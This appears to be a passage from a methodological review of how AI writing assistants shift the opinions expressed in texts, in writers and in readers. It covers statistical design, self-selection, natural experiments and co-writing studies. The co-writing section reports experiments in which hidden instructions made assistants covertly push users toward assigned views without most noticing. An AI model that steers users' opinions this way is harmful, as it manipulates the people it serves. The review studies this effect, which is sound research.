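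The intercept is the average shift only if the two sides have symmetrical codes, such as −½ and +½. Suppose posts against a proposal shift by +0.10 and posts in favour by +0.02. With symmetrical codes and equal numbers of posts on both sides, the intercept is the average, 0.06. If the analyst codes "against" as 0 and "in favour" as 1, the intercept is 0.10, the shift of the opposing posts alone.

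The wording of the request would be more useful as a fixed effect. Three versions provide little information about how much requests vary in general, and asking for a more engaging post is likely to encourage exaggeration. Separate estimates for each version would show whether that one accounts for most of the shift.

When gemma-3-12b-it improved tweets, the 95 per cent credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) excluded zero on all six topics. The model moved tweets in favour of abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. Results were similar for the other models and the drafting task, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant shift. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) add in their own summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*,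 that the models tended to favour gun control and legal marijuana and to oppose the death penalty.

The team shows the intercepts in charts but gives the exact rates at which rewrites switched sides. These rates let us calculate by how many percentage points each model would change the share of texts in favour if half the originals were in favour and half against.

| Topic | gemma-3-12b-it | gpt-5.6-luna | Lowest and highest of the nine models |
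|---|---|---|---|
| **Improving tweets** | | | |
| Feminism | +30.2 | +8.9 | +6.5 to +30.2 |
| Acknowledging climate change | +25.1 | +7.1 | +7.1 to +25.1 |
| Abortion | +7.5 | +2.4 | +0.8 to +8.2 |
| Hillary Clinton | +5.5 | +0.9 | +0.9 to +5.6 |
| Donald Trump | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 to +2.3 |
| Atheism | −9.0 | +1.0 | −9.0 to +1.0 |
| **Drafting posts from arguments** | | | |
| Abortion | +20.7 | +8.2 | +7.2 to +20.7 |
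| Gun control | +15.7 | +10.1 | +6.7 to +18.1 |
| Nuclear energy | +13.4 | +4.6 | +3.9 to +13.8 |
| Marijuana legalisation | +12.4 | +6.8 | +6.8 to +15.8 |
| Minimum wage | +4.2 | +3.5 | +2.6 to +12.4 |
| Cloning | +2.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 to +2.9 |
| School uniforms | +1.4 | +0.4 | −0.9 to +7.0 |
| Death penalty | −10.7 | −4.8 | −10.7 to −4.8 |

In 10 of the 14 rows, all nine models moved the share in the same direction, which is good evidence of a common shift on those topics. But the size of the change varied a lot between models, averaging 3.5 points over the 14 rows for gpt-5.6-luna and 9.1 for the Ministral model. The push against atheism also looks less universal than it does in the summary, since gpt-5.6-luna switched more posts towards atheism than away from it.

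The results varied more by topic than by AI model, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points across the averages for the 14 rows and 2.0 points across the averages for the nine models. Tsirtsis's team fitted each combination of AI model and topic separately, so its statistical model has no term for variation between topics. A single statistical model fitted to all the data could estimate that variation and would also pool the noisier estimates.

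The main analysis leaves out rewrites that switched sides. This exclusion depends on the size of the shift, so it pulls the estimate towards zero. Imagine a post that scores 0.40, and rewrites that score 0.10 higher on average with a standard deviation of 0.10. Half of the rewrites score above 0.50 and drop out. The rest have an average shift of only 0.02.

Some of the excluded rewrites blatantly change the opinion expressed. One tweet used the hashtag #climatechangehoax and mocked a report of ice cracking in summer. A model apparently missed the sarcasm and turned the tweet into an earnest warning about the climate, raising its score from 0.207 to 0.974. The team's reanalysis that includes these cases would be the better main result for measuring what the models produce.

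No live users took part, so the experiment cannot estimate s, the variation in shift between users. The random effect for text partly replaces s, but it does not capture how users reject suggestions or ask for others. Tsirtsis and colleagues propose adding human participants to check the classifiers and to see which edits people adopt.

### How topics limit precision

Suppose 1,000 users each write about three of 20 topics, once with the assistant and once without. This gives 3,000 assisted texts, each with an unaided partner. The shift varies with a standard deviation of 4 points across topics and 6 across users, and the remaining noise in a single difference has a standard deviation of 19. If the design is balanced, the variance of the average shift is

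4²/20 + 6²/1,000 + 19²/3,000 = 0.800 + 0.036 + 0.120 = 0.956,

so the standard error is √0.956 = 0.98. The 20 topics account for 84 per cent of the variance, although shifts differ less between topics than between users.

| Study | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 topics, 1,000 users, 3,000 assisted texts | 0.98 |
| The same study, ignoring variation between topics | 0.40 |
| 20 topics, 10,000 users, 30,000 assisted texts | 0.90 |
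| 100 topics, 1,000 users, 3,000 assisted texts | 0.56 |

Adding ten times as many users and texts barely reduces the standard error, whereas spreading the original 3,000 texts over 100 topics nearly halves it. Similarly, Zins and Burgard found that interviewer effects strongly inflate the usual design effects in some survey countries. A planner who attributes that inflation to the sampling design may pay for more respondents when more interviewers would reduce the error further.

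If the estimated shift is 2 points, the 95 per cent interval is 0.1 to 3.9. An analyst who leaves out the topic variance would report 1.2 to 2.8. Because leaving it out makes the standard error too small, a test at the 5 per cent level would also falsely detect an average shift in about 43 per cent of such studies if the assistant had none over the whole population of topics.

The sample sizes calculated earlier for detecting a 2-point shift therefore apply only to a fixed list of topics. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point shift across topics in general, the study needs a standard error of about 0.71. With 20 topics, the topic variance alone gives a standard error of 0.89, which adding users cannot reduce. The study needs at least 32 topics with unlimited users, or 46 with the 1,000 users and 3,000 assisted texts in the example.

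The model also gives an estimate for each topic. With 150 assisted texts on a topic, the standard error of that topic's average shift is about 1.6 points. If that average is 10 and the average over all topics is 2, partial pooling lowers the topic's estimate to about 8.9. This guards against reporting the most extreme of 20 noisy estimates at face value.

Topics may be treated as fixed when the study covers every topic its conclusion is about. A campaign group studying one referendum needs to ask only about that referendum, and a platform may care only about its ten most discussed issues. The standard error then excludes the topic variance, and the smaller value (0.40 in the example) is correct. If the 20 topics are a random sample from a complete list of 40, the topic term in the variance is multiplied by 1 − 20/40 and the standard error is 0.75.

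Treating topics as random does not make them representative, however. The 13 topics in the editing experiment come from two datasets built for stance-detection research. Most are well-known controversies, and an assistant might behave quite differently on a local planning dispute.

### When users become more alike

An assistant can also pull users' opinions closer together, and a model that lets only the average change may produce a false shift in the average as a result. The risk is greatest with yes-or-no labels. Suppose unaided stances follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20, and assisted stances have the same mean but a standard deviation of 12. The share above 50 rises from 69 to 80 per cent. A standard probit regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes that assumes the same spread in both conditions, would wrongly estimate a shift of 6.7 points.

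With numerical scores, the remedy is a second equation for the spread:

log σ = α + γA.

Here σ is the standard deviation of stance, α sets its value for unaided text, and γ is the change with the assistant. In the example, exp(γ) = 12/20 = 0.6, while the estimated shift stays at zero. Yes-or-no labels alone are not enough to fit this model, because one percentage per condition cannot determine both a mean and a spread.

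The random slopes need similar care. Take an assistant that moves every user a fifth of the way towards the average, and users whose unaided stances have a standard deviation of 20. A user 20 points above the average shifts by −4, so s has a standard deviation of 4 and a correlation of −1 with the user's unaided stance. The variance of assisted stance is

20² + 4² − 2 × 20 × 4 = 256,

which gives a standard deviation of 16, as it should. Analysts sometimes set this correlation to zero to make a model easier to fit. The variance would then be 20² + 4² = 416, so the model would imply that the assistant spreads users out. The correlation between unaided stance and shift must therefore stay in the model, for u and, when opinions differ by topic, for w as well.

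The noise may also differ between conditions, since raters may agree more about tidy AI prose than about clumsy human prose. To distinguish lower noise from real convergence among users, a study needs several texts from each user in both conditions, and ideally two independent scores per text.

### Checking the model

Analysts should plot the residuals, the gaps between observed and fitted scores, separately for assisted and unaided text. The residuals commonly bend downwards near the top of the scale, because a text at 97 cannot move up by 5 points and the fitted values are too high. A model for bounded or ordered scores can fix this. Opinions on divisive topics also tend to form two clusters, whereas the usual model assumes a single bell curve. This mismatch seldom affects the estimated average shift much, but it can distort the estimates for individual users.

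Refitting the model without each topic in turn is an easy way to find influential topics. The average change over the 14 rows of the editing experiment is 6.0 percentage points, and it falls to 4.9 without feminism. If removing one topic can change the sign of the average, the results by topic matter more than the average.

It is sensible to check the priors the same way, by halving and doubling the scale of every prior on a standard deviation and seeing which estimates change. With only three assistants or three request wordings, some change in the estimated spread between them is unavoidable. If the estimate of the common shift also changes noticeably, the data are too weak to support a firm conclusion about it.

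The last check is how topics are coded as left-wing or right-wing. Nine of the 13 topics have a fairly clear side in American politics: abortion, climate change, feminism, Clinton, Trump, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana and the minimum wage. Counting abortion once and reversing Trump and the death penalty, the nine models raised the share of texts on the left-wing side by 9.2 points on average. Adding nuclear energy as a right-wing cause lowers the figure to 7.5, while adding it as a left-wing cause gives 9.1. The average shift is to the left either way, but this one debatable coding choice changes its size by more than a point and a half.

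## Estimating the shift when users choose for themselves

Most data on writing assistants come from ordinary use, where nobody assigns anything at random. A platform may hold millions of assisted texts and millions of unaided ones, but the gap between their average stances has two parts:

gap = shift in the assisted texts + difference in what the two sets of writers would have written unaided.

Suppose assisted texts average 58 out of 100 and unaided texts average 52. The assistant raised its users' average by 1 point if they would have averaged 57 without it, or by 8 points if they would have averaged 50, but the logs would look the same in both cases.

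### What users choose

People who use a writing assistant may differ in age, education and politics from people who do not. Comparing each person's assisted texts with the same person's unaided texts removes these stable differences, but people also choose which texts to write with help. Someone might write an angry comment about a bus lane unaided and use the assistant for a careful letter to the council on the same subject. The letter would probably be milder even without AI.

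If users can choose among several assistants, some may pick one whose reputation suits their politics, and the texts written with it will then lean the way its users do. Users also choose which drafts to keep. If someone rejects a draft but then types something similar, the platform may record the text as unaided, and part of the shift will be hidden in the comparison group.

### One interviewer per area

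Schnell and Kreuter explain that nationwide face-to-face surveys usually sample respondents in small areas, for organisational and financial reasons. Many also save money by assigning each interviewer to a single area. *The anchoring method* gives the US National Survey of Family Growth as an example and points out that this completely confounds differences between areas with differences between interviewers. If answers in one area are unusually alike, the cause could be similarities among the residents or the influence of the interviewer.

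Such a survey can still have correct standard errors if the analyst treats each area as a cluster, which captures the variation from areas and interviewers together. But the analyst can't tell how much of that variation came from the interviewers. The same problem arises with writing assistants if each employer buys one product for all its staff, because any difference between products is then also a difference between employers.

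Some survey methods require random allocation to interviewers in only a random subset of areas, and allow a single interviewer in each of the others. Researchers could similarly ask a random sample of employers to assign each staff member at random to one of two or three products. That would show how much the products differ without an experiment at every employer.

Even without this strict pattern, differences in whom each interviewer reaches or recruits can look like interviewer effects. When these differences come from interviewers' working hours, *The anchoring method* calls the resulting correlation "spurious", because the hours affect which people each interviewer speaks to but not how those people answer. West and Elliott (2014) treat total interviewer variance as a combination of nonresponse error, which depends on who takes part, and measurement error, which depends on how they answer.

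Survey managers who confuse an interviewer's effect on answers with differences in who was interviewed may retrain interviewers who did nothing wrong. An analyst of writing assistants could likewise wrongly conclude that a product shifts its users' opinions to the right when it is just popular with conservatives.

### Self-selection inside a randomised study

The problem remains even with random assignment if the analysis divides people by what they chose to do. In a user study by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The team randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 access to gpt-4o-mini, to use however they liked.

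In a pilot with eight people, about half of those with access to the model hardly used it to generate text, so the team split the 55 by behaviour. The 28 light users reported that the model had generated less than 40 per cent of their essay, and their chat transcripts confirmed this. The other 27 were classed as heavy users. GPT-4o then classified every essay as for, against or neutral.

The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if, for illustration, a third of the control essays were neutral, 56 per cent of the heavy users' essays would be. The paper gives the p-value as 0.017 in one place and as below 0.036 in another.

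Participants decided how heavily to use the model after the random assignment. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness might well leave the essay to the model, and would probably have written a neutral one alone. The team settled the groups before analysing the results, which prevents anyone from choosing groups to suit a conclusion but does not make heavy users comparable with the control group. Light users' essays resembled the control group's, and the team takes this as evidence that some ways of using a model avoid distortion. But the light users may be the people who already had something of their own to say.

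Comparing the 45 with all 55 would avoid this problem, but the paper does not report that comparison for stance. Its result can be bracketed, though. If light users wrote neutral essays at the control group's rate, the rate in the whole group with access was

(27 × 1.689 + 28 × 1) / 55 = 1.34

times the control group's. For access to have made no difference, light users would have to have written neutral essays at only 0.34 times the control rate. Self-selection could therefore explain the whole result only if it sorted people very sharply, or with some help from chance.

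Still, 100 people are too few for a firm conclusion. With a third of control essays neutral, a rate 1.34 times as high is 11 percentage points higher, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about −8 to 30 points. The published comparison shows that people who relied heavily on the model handed in more neutral essays than people without it, but it does not establish how many of those essays were neutral because of the model. The result also concerns a pull to the middle, not a shift towards one side, since neutral essays can replace essays on either side.

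A question about money and happiness before the essay would have helped, but the questionnaire covered only writing and AI. Both groups answered questions about their confidence and habits as writers. In a larger study, researchers could use such answers to predict who would become a heavy user, then compare the likely heavy users in the two randomised groups, a comparison that participants' later choices would not affect.

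### How the anchoring method works

When random assignment is impossible, *The anchoring method* uses a second variable that the intermediary cannot have altered. For a writing study, the model is

anchor = μ₁ + ε₁

stance = μ₂ + b + ε₂.

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are population averages, and b is the push of the assistant the person used, which varies between assistants and averages zero. The terms ε₁ and ε₂ are the person's own deviations, which may be correlated. The assistant's push enters only the second equation, so if one assistant's users have unusual anchors, the difference must come from who they are. The correlation indicates how unusual their texts should be for the same reason, and the model attributes only the rest of the difference in their texts to the assistant.

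Suppose the users of three assistants rate their agreement with a proposal before writing about it. Users whose ratings are 10 points higher typically write texts that are 8 points more in favour.

| Assistant | Average earlier rating | Average stance of texts | Stance expected from the rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 46 | 47 | −1 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 64 | 63 | +1 |

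The texts written with A and C are 18 points apart, but the assistants account for only 2 of those points.

Analysts more often use variables like the earlier rating as predictors in the regression, as Hox did with respondents' age and loneliness. The estimated average then applies to people with particular values of those variables, unless the analyst centres them first. The anchoring method instead treats the anchor as a second outcome, so μ₂ is the average for the whole population.

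### The US telephone health survey

*The anchoring method* tests the approach on the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, the large annual US health survey in which interviewer effects seemed to multiply some variances by 10 or more. The outcome is how respondents to the 2012 survey rated their own health, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). An ordinary regression first combines four facts about each respondent (age, sex, whether they are white and whether they have a college degree) into one predicted health rating, which serves as the anchor.

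These variables suit the purpose because they are related both to health and to the time of day when people answer the phone, and because interviewers are unlikely to change the answers much. The article fits the model separately for each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. It then divides the variance of average health, allowing for interviewers, by the variance it would have if all answers were independent.

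| Method | Average ratio | Range | States where the ratio fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2.06 | 1.00 to 8.45 | |
| Ordinary adjustment | 1.85 | 0.90 to 4.17 | 31 of 51 |
| Anchoring | 1.51 | 1.00 to 3.72 | 45 of 51 |

Anchoring removed about half of the average excess over 1. Two Bayesian versions reduced the average less, to 1.79 and 1.70. Nobody knows the true interviewer effects in this survey, so the argument that a lower figure is more accurate depends on the anchors and on the article's simulations. In those simulations, the method worked well when anchor and outcome were strongly related.

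The method also assumes that the anchor predicts differences between the groups as well as it predicts differences within them. A noisy anchor breaks this assumption. Suppose two assistants have no effect, but their users' opinions differ by 10 points. If the anchor has a reliability of 0.6, the model attributes only about 6 points to the users and wrongly attributes the other 4 to the assistants. Averaging four equally reliable measurements raises the reliability to 0.86 and cuts the false difference to 1.4 points.

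### Anchors for writers

A user's earlier unaided posts on the same topic are probably the best anchor available in ordinary platform data. They are related to what the user writes now, and the same scorer can rate both. But it is hard to be sure that a post written since late 2022 was unaided, because the author may have used a chatbot elsewhere. Older posts are more likely to be unaided, but their authors may have changed their minds since. Many users have never posted on the topic, and those who have are likely to care about it more than most.

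A platform could instead ask users how much they agree with a proposition before they start writing. A single answer is noisy, so two or three questions are better. Earlier sessions with the assistant may already have changed the user's opinion, in which case the answers include part of the assistant's effect and the model will subtract that part from the estimated shift. Asking may also change what users write, because people who have just stated a position may try to stick to it.

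The assistant cannot change a user's age, sex or education, but on many topics these traits only weakly predict an individual's stance, so they would leave much of the difference between products' users unexplained. The platform must also get them from something other than the text, because an assistant that makes everyone sound like a graduate would distort any guesses about age or education based on writing style.

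When no good anchor exists, *The anchoring method* recommends adjusting for as many characteristics as possible and reporting the uncertainty, though a clean estimate may be impossible. It also says the method cannot replace true random allocation, which deals with unobserved differences as well as observed ones.

### When there is only one assistant

The method estimates how much intermediaries vary, so it needs several of them, and any shift they all share disappears into μ₂.

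An analyst studying only one assistant therefore needs to compare its users with non-users, and can use the anchor to make that comparison fairer. In the example at the start of this section, assisted texts averaged 58 and unaided ones 52. Suppose the users' earlier ratings averaged 54 and the non-users' 50, with the same slope of 0.8. The difference in earlier ratings accounts for 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 of the 6 points, which leaves an estimated shift of 2.8.

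This estimate is correct only if users and non-users with the same earlier rating would have written the same thing without the assistant. If the users would have been 2.8 points more in favour anyway, perhaps because they use the assistant mainly for formal campaign letters, its true effect is zero. Readers can judge whether such a hidden difference is plausible if the report states how large it would have to be to account for the whole estimate.

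The alternative is to follow the same people from before they first used the assistant until afterwards, and compare their change in expressed opinion with that of non-users (difference-in-differences). The estimate is doubtful if the two groups were already diverging before the users started. Even if the groups had moved in parallel until then, the estimate could still be wrong, since joining a campaign may lead someone both to take up the assistant and to express different opinions.

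### Sudden changes in access

Sometimes an assistant appears, disappears or changes for reasons unrelated to its users' opinions. These events help estimate the shift because users did not choose their timing.

| Break | Main assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Opinions in places with and without the assistant would have moved in parallel | They were already diverging before the release |
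| Outage | The people who write during the outage are the usual ones | Fewer texts than usual, or writers with unusual earlier stances |
| Ban | Opinions in the country with the ban and in the comparison country would have moved in parallel | The change does not reverse when the ban ends, or depends on the comparison country |
| Version change | Nothing else that affects the texts changed on that date | Unaided texts on the same platform jump too |

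An outage lasts only hours, so opinions have little time to change, but people can postpone their writing. Suppose a fifth of the usual writers wait until the assistant is back, and their texts would have averaged 10 points below everyone else's. The average during the outage is then 2 points too high, an error that could easily be as large as the effect under study. Researchers should include everything regular users post in those hours, whether or not they tried to open the assistant, and check the following hours for postponed texts.

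When an assistant changes versions, researchers can compare the new version only with the old one, not with unaided writing. LinkedIn's switch to a proofreader, for example, could show only how its two tools differ. If the old version is still available, researchers can run the same logged requests through both to confirm that the difference comes from the model.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy, and OpenAI disabled access for users there. The ban lasted about four weeks. Researchers have used it mainly to study programmers, because their work on the code-sharing site GitHub is easy to count. The results show both the uses and the limits of studying such an interruption.

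*Beyond Code* (2025) compared developers in Italy with developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. It estimated the effects of the ban and of its end separately, which provides the reversal test in the table. It notes that the mix of users may differ between countries, and it relied on the locations people gave on their profiles.

The estimates depend heavily on whom researchers follow and for how long. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* followed more than 8,000 professional GitHub users and found that Italian developers' output fell by around half in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although less experienced users were affected, most strongly two days after the ban. It also found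 no difference in trends before the ban, which is reassuring, although a noisy test can miss a real difference.

The quick recovery is a problem for measuring stance. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* also tracked Google searches and the use of Tor, software that can disguise a user's location, and found a significant increase in attempts to get around the ban. People who succeeded still had the assistant, and others may have switched to another one, so researchers need to measure the change in use as well as the change in stance.

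If a ban lowers the share of texts written with an assistant from 30 to 15 per cent, and the assistant shifts stance by 2 points, the country's average changes by 0.3 points. With a standard deviation of 25, detecting that change by comparison with another country would take about 218,000 independent texts per country in each period. A large platform has that many, but over four weeks the news can easily move opinion by more than 0.3 points in one country but not the other.

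### ChatGPT's release and political writing on Reddit

Studies of writing have also compared texts from before and after ChatGPT's release. *Impact of ChatGPT on the writing style of condensed matter physicists* (2024) notes that physicists' English may improve without ChatGPT and that their co-authors change, so it compares the change in one group of authors with the change in another. When everyone gets access at once, this comparison depends on one group adopting ChatGPT more than the other. If ChatGPT shifts both groups by 3 points, the estimated effect is zero.

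In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservative Reddit users had begun writing more alike after the release of ChatGPT, while progressive users had not. Liu withdrew the result that November in a second version of the paper. *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed all 6,056,593 comments, posted from 2019 to 2025 on two political forums, and found that the effect disappeared.

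The original similarity measure rose with comment length. Cutting the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10 lowered their measured similarity by eight times the effect Liu had reported. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, which looked like a break in similarity on this measure. When Liu used a better text encoder and compared only comments of similar length, the jump among conservatives fell from 0.96 standard deviations to 0.13, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.48.

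Liu measured similarity, not stance, but the same thing could happen to a stance score that depends on length. Writing assistants often change the length of texts, as Change.org's AI tool did with petitions. Scoring texts within bands of similar length is a useful check, but it can hide part of the real effect if the change in stance is in the added sentences.

The reanalysis also shows that an analyst's assumption about trends can determine the result. The difference between conservatives and progressives changed by 0.04 standard deviations after the release when the model let each group follow its own earlier trend, but by −2.6 when both groups had to share one trend. The second result is highly significant, but it reflects the groups' different rates of change before 2022.

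Liu then tried more than two thousand other dates as the supposed break. The difference between the two groups at ChatGPT's release ranked at about the 60th percentile, meaning that about 40% of these arbitrary dates produced a larger difference. This test is easy to run, and every before-and-after study of an assistant should include it.

The people posting had also changed. Among authors with at least five comments before ChatGPT's release and at least five after, Liu found no significant jump. Following the same authors keeps the population fixed, but it leaves out anyone who started or stopped posting because of AI. Left-wing and right-wing comments became more alike between 2019 and 2022. A study that compared only 2019 with 2023 could have attributed this change to ChatGPT, even though it was complete before the release.

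## Following the shift to writers' beliefs, readers and public opinion

An assistant may shift the opinion a text expresses, the writer's own opinion and public opinion, but these are separate outcomes. A writer may accept a suggested sentence to save time without changing their mind, or reject every suggestion and still come away with a different opinion. Either text may persuade thousands of readers or none. A stance score measures only the text. To find out whether writers changed their minds, researchers have to ask them afterwards, without the assistant. To measure public opinion, they also have to survey people who never post anything.

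### Do writers come to believe what they wrote?

The experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) started this line of research. In it, 1,506 American adults answered a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue in one group that social media is good for society and in the other that it is bad. Another 500 people labelled the view each sentence expressed, and the writers answered a survey about social media.

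Writers with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average stance of the texts moved by 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

Opinions moved about 40 per cent as far as the texts. In the survey, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35 per cent of the control group. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant produced one of 0.19. The 40 per cent figure is rough, because a single survey answer is probably noisier than an average over five or more sentences, and noise makes a standardised effect look smaller.

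Jakesch's team did not ask for writers' opinions beforehand, in case the question influenced the writing. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in the second of two experiments in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*. Both experiments provided the evidence of carry-over discussed earlier. *Science Advances* published the study in March 2026, and Dolan (2026) describes the designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

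In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some had an assistant that favoured testing, some wrote alone, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the assistant's users ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift.

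About 30 per cent of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, and their opinions shifted too. Comparing people by what they chose to do is usually unreliable, but here the bias probably makes the shift look smaller than it was. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted nothing were probably less keen on testing to begin with.

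For the second experiment, the team asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of those who used the assistant later moved towards its side, while the control group's did not.

Few participants noticed any bias in the assistant's suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of participants who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the 2023 experiment, only 10 per cent of the people whose views matched the assistant's thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose views did not. Asking users whether an assistant influenced them therefore cannot replace measuring their opinions.

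Warnings did not help either, whether the team told people about the bias before or after they wrote. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped", but that may be too strong. If the 1,097 people were split evenly into four groups, each had about 270, and the experiment could easily have missed the effect of a warning that cut the shift by a quarter.

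### Assistants built to be biased

The researchers made these assistants biased on purpose. The results show what a slanted assistant can do, but not what any particular product does.

Jakesch and colleagues first gave their model one hidden instruction, at the start, to support an assigned opinion. Its suggestions did so until a writer argued strongly for the other side, and then they matched the writer's view. The team added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to bring the suggestions back to the assigned side. In the finished version, 86 per cent of the full sentences the model suggested supported that side. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, and its suggestions will often match its user's view.

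Suppose an ordinary assistant shifts texts by 2 points where stance has a standard deviation of 25, which is a shift of 0.08 standard deviations. If opinions again moved 40 per cent as far, they would move by 0.032 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 15,000 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. This is why researchers use a strong slant. But nobody has shown that the 40 per cent holds for a weak slant, which might not affect beliefs at all.

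No one knows how long the effect lasts, either. Both studies surveyed people soon after they wrote, and Dolan notes that the shift might fade over weeks or build up with repeated use. A follow-up survey a month later would cost little compared with the original experiment.

### How suggestions steer a writer

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while people write. They had 19 people write with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while playing back a recording of the session.

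Suggestions appeared after a second or two without typing, which is often when a writer is working out what to say. Several participants said that they stopped thinking about their own next sentence and started reading the assistant's. They asked themselves whether they agreed with it, and many accepted anything they did not disagree with. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants often went on to support an accepted idea with examples from their own lives, which made the idea feel like their own. They felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered.

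The team also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, sorting the content into 20 topics such as loneliness and access to news. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the text by 3.97. When the team counted only words that people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Writers with the assistant took 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, presumably because reading suggestions takes time.

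Those odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because a suggestion continues what the writer has already typed. Someone who has begun a sentence about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues say that the work is not strictly causal. The comparison between the randomised groups is stronger evidence. People with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction and bullying. But these data come from the same sessions as the 2023 result, so they help to explain that result without confirming it independently.

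If this account is right, it matters whether people form their own arguments before using AI. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. Researchers could test the effect of that habit by randomly assigning half the participants to list their arguments before the assistant appears. An experiment in which everyone first writes alone, as in the main study by Röttger and colleagues, would also be poorly suited to detecting changes in writers' beliefs.

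### An opponent who changed few minds

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that opinions barely shifted when people argued with a chatbot. The researchers assigned each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics and set GPT-4o to argue against that person's view. One group debated an ordinary chatbot for at least ten minutes, and another debated one that had personal information about them. The control group read a written statement opposing their view.

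| Group | Average change in participants' opinion, on a 5-point scale | Average change in the chatbot's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The chatbots gave more ground than the people did, much as GPT-3 followed its writers until Jakesch's team prevented it.

This is weak evidence against the writing experiments. The control group also read an opposing argument, so the comparison measures what conversation adds to a statement, not the chatbot's total effect. The changes are also absolute values, so a person who moved away from the chatbot's position counts the same as one who moved towards it, and so does a person who just answered a little differently the second time. The study is also small, and the published standard deviations give the difference of 0.12 between the ordinary chatbot and the statement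 a 95 per cent interval from about −0.22 to 0.46.

There may still be a real difference between the two situations. People who debate an opponent know that its arguments are meant to change their minds and can prepare a reply, while people who write with an assistant think it is helping them say what they already believe. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same slanted model to some people as a debating partner and to others as a writing assistant, then measuring the signed change in opinion in both groups.

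### What readers make of the text

Röttger and colleagues ran two studies of readers in June 2026, using pairs of paragraphs from their earlier writing experiment. Each pair contained the writer's own version and the AI-assisted one, and they had readers' ratings of both on 20 qualities. They averaged the size of the difference across the qualities and called the result distortion. They then picked the 200 pairs with the most distortion and the 200 with the least.

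In the first of these studies, 802 readers played a trust game. For each paragraph, a reader had 20p and could give some of it to the author. Readers believed the author would receive three times the amount they gave and could choose how much to return, but the returns were in fact fixed. In the second study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it.

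| Difference between AI-assisted and unaided paragraphs | All pairs | Least distorted | Most distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra money given to the author | 1.56p | 0.58p | 2.49p |
| Extra movement towards the paragraph's position, out of 100 | 1.41 | no significant difference | 2.87 |

Trust and persuasion both rose with distortion, but the team selected the pairs for their distortion rather than assigning it at random. In the main study, AI changed people's writing most when their own paragraphs were weak. The most distorted pairs may therefore contain many weak human paragraphs, and almost any competent rewrite would persuade more readers than those would.

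Distortion here also includes much more than changes in stance. AI assistance raised ratings of informativeness far more than ratings of extremity, and readers may have responded to the extra information. To isolate the effect of stance, researchers could generate several AI paragraphs from the same bullet points, choose ones that differ in stance but are similarly clear and informative, and show each reader one at random.

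The persuasion figures measure movement towards whatever position a paragraph argued for, whether left or right. If equal numbers of assisted paragraphs argue for and against a proposal, the extra persuasion cancels out across readers. If 70 per cent argue for it, the average reader of an assisted paragraph moves an extra (0.7 − 0.3) × 1.41 = 0.56 points in favour. So an assistant with a directional shift of zero could still move public opinion if one side uses it more than the other.

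### Adding up the public record

Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 people's minds in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. Getting from an experiment to a claim like that takes several steps, and the easiest is to work out how far an assistant shifts the texts that people publish:

shift in the public record = share of texts assisted × average shift in the assisted texts.

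If people write 30 per cent of posts with the assistant and it shifts those by 2 points, the average post moves by 0.6 points.

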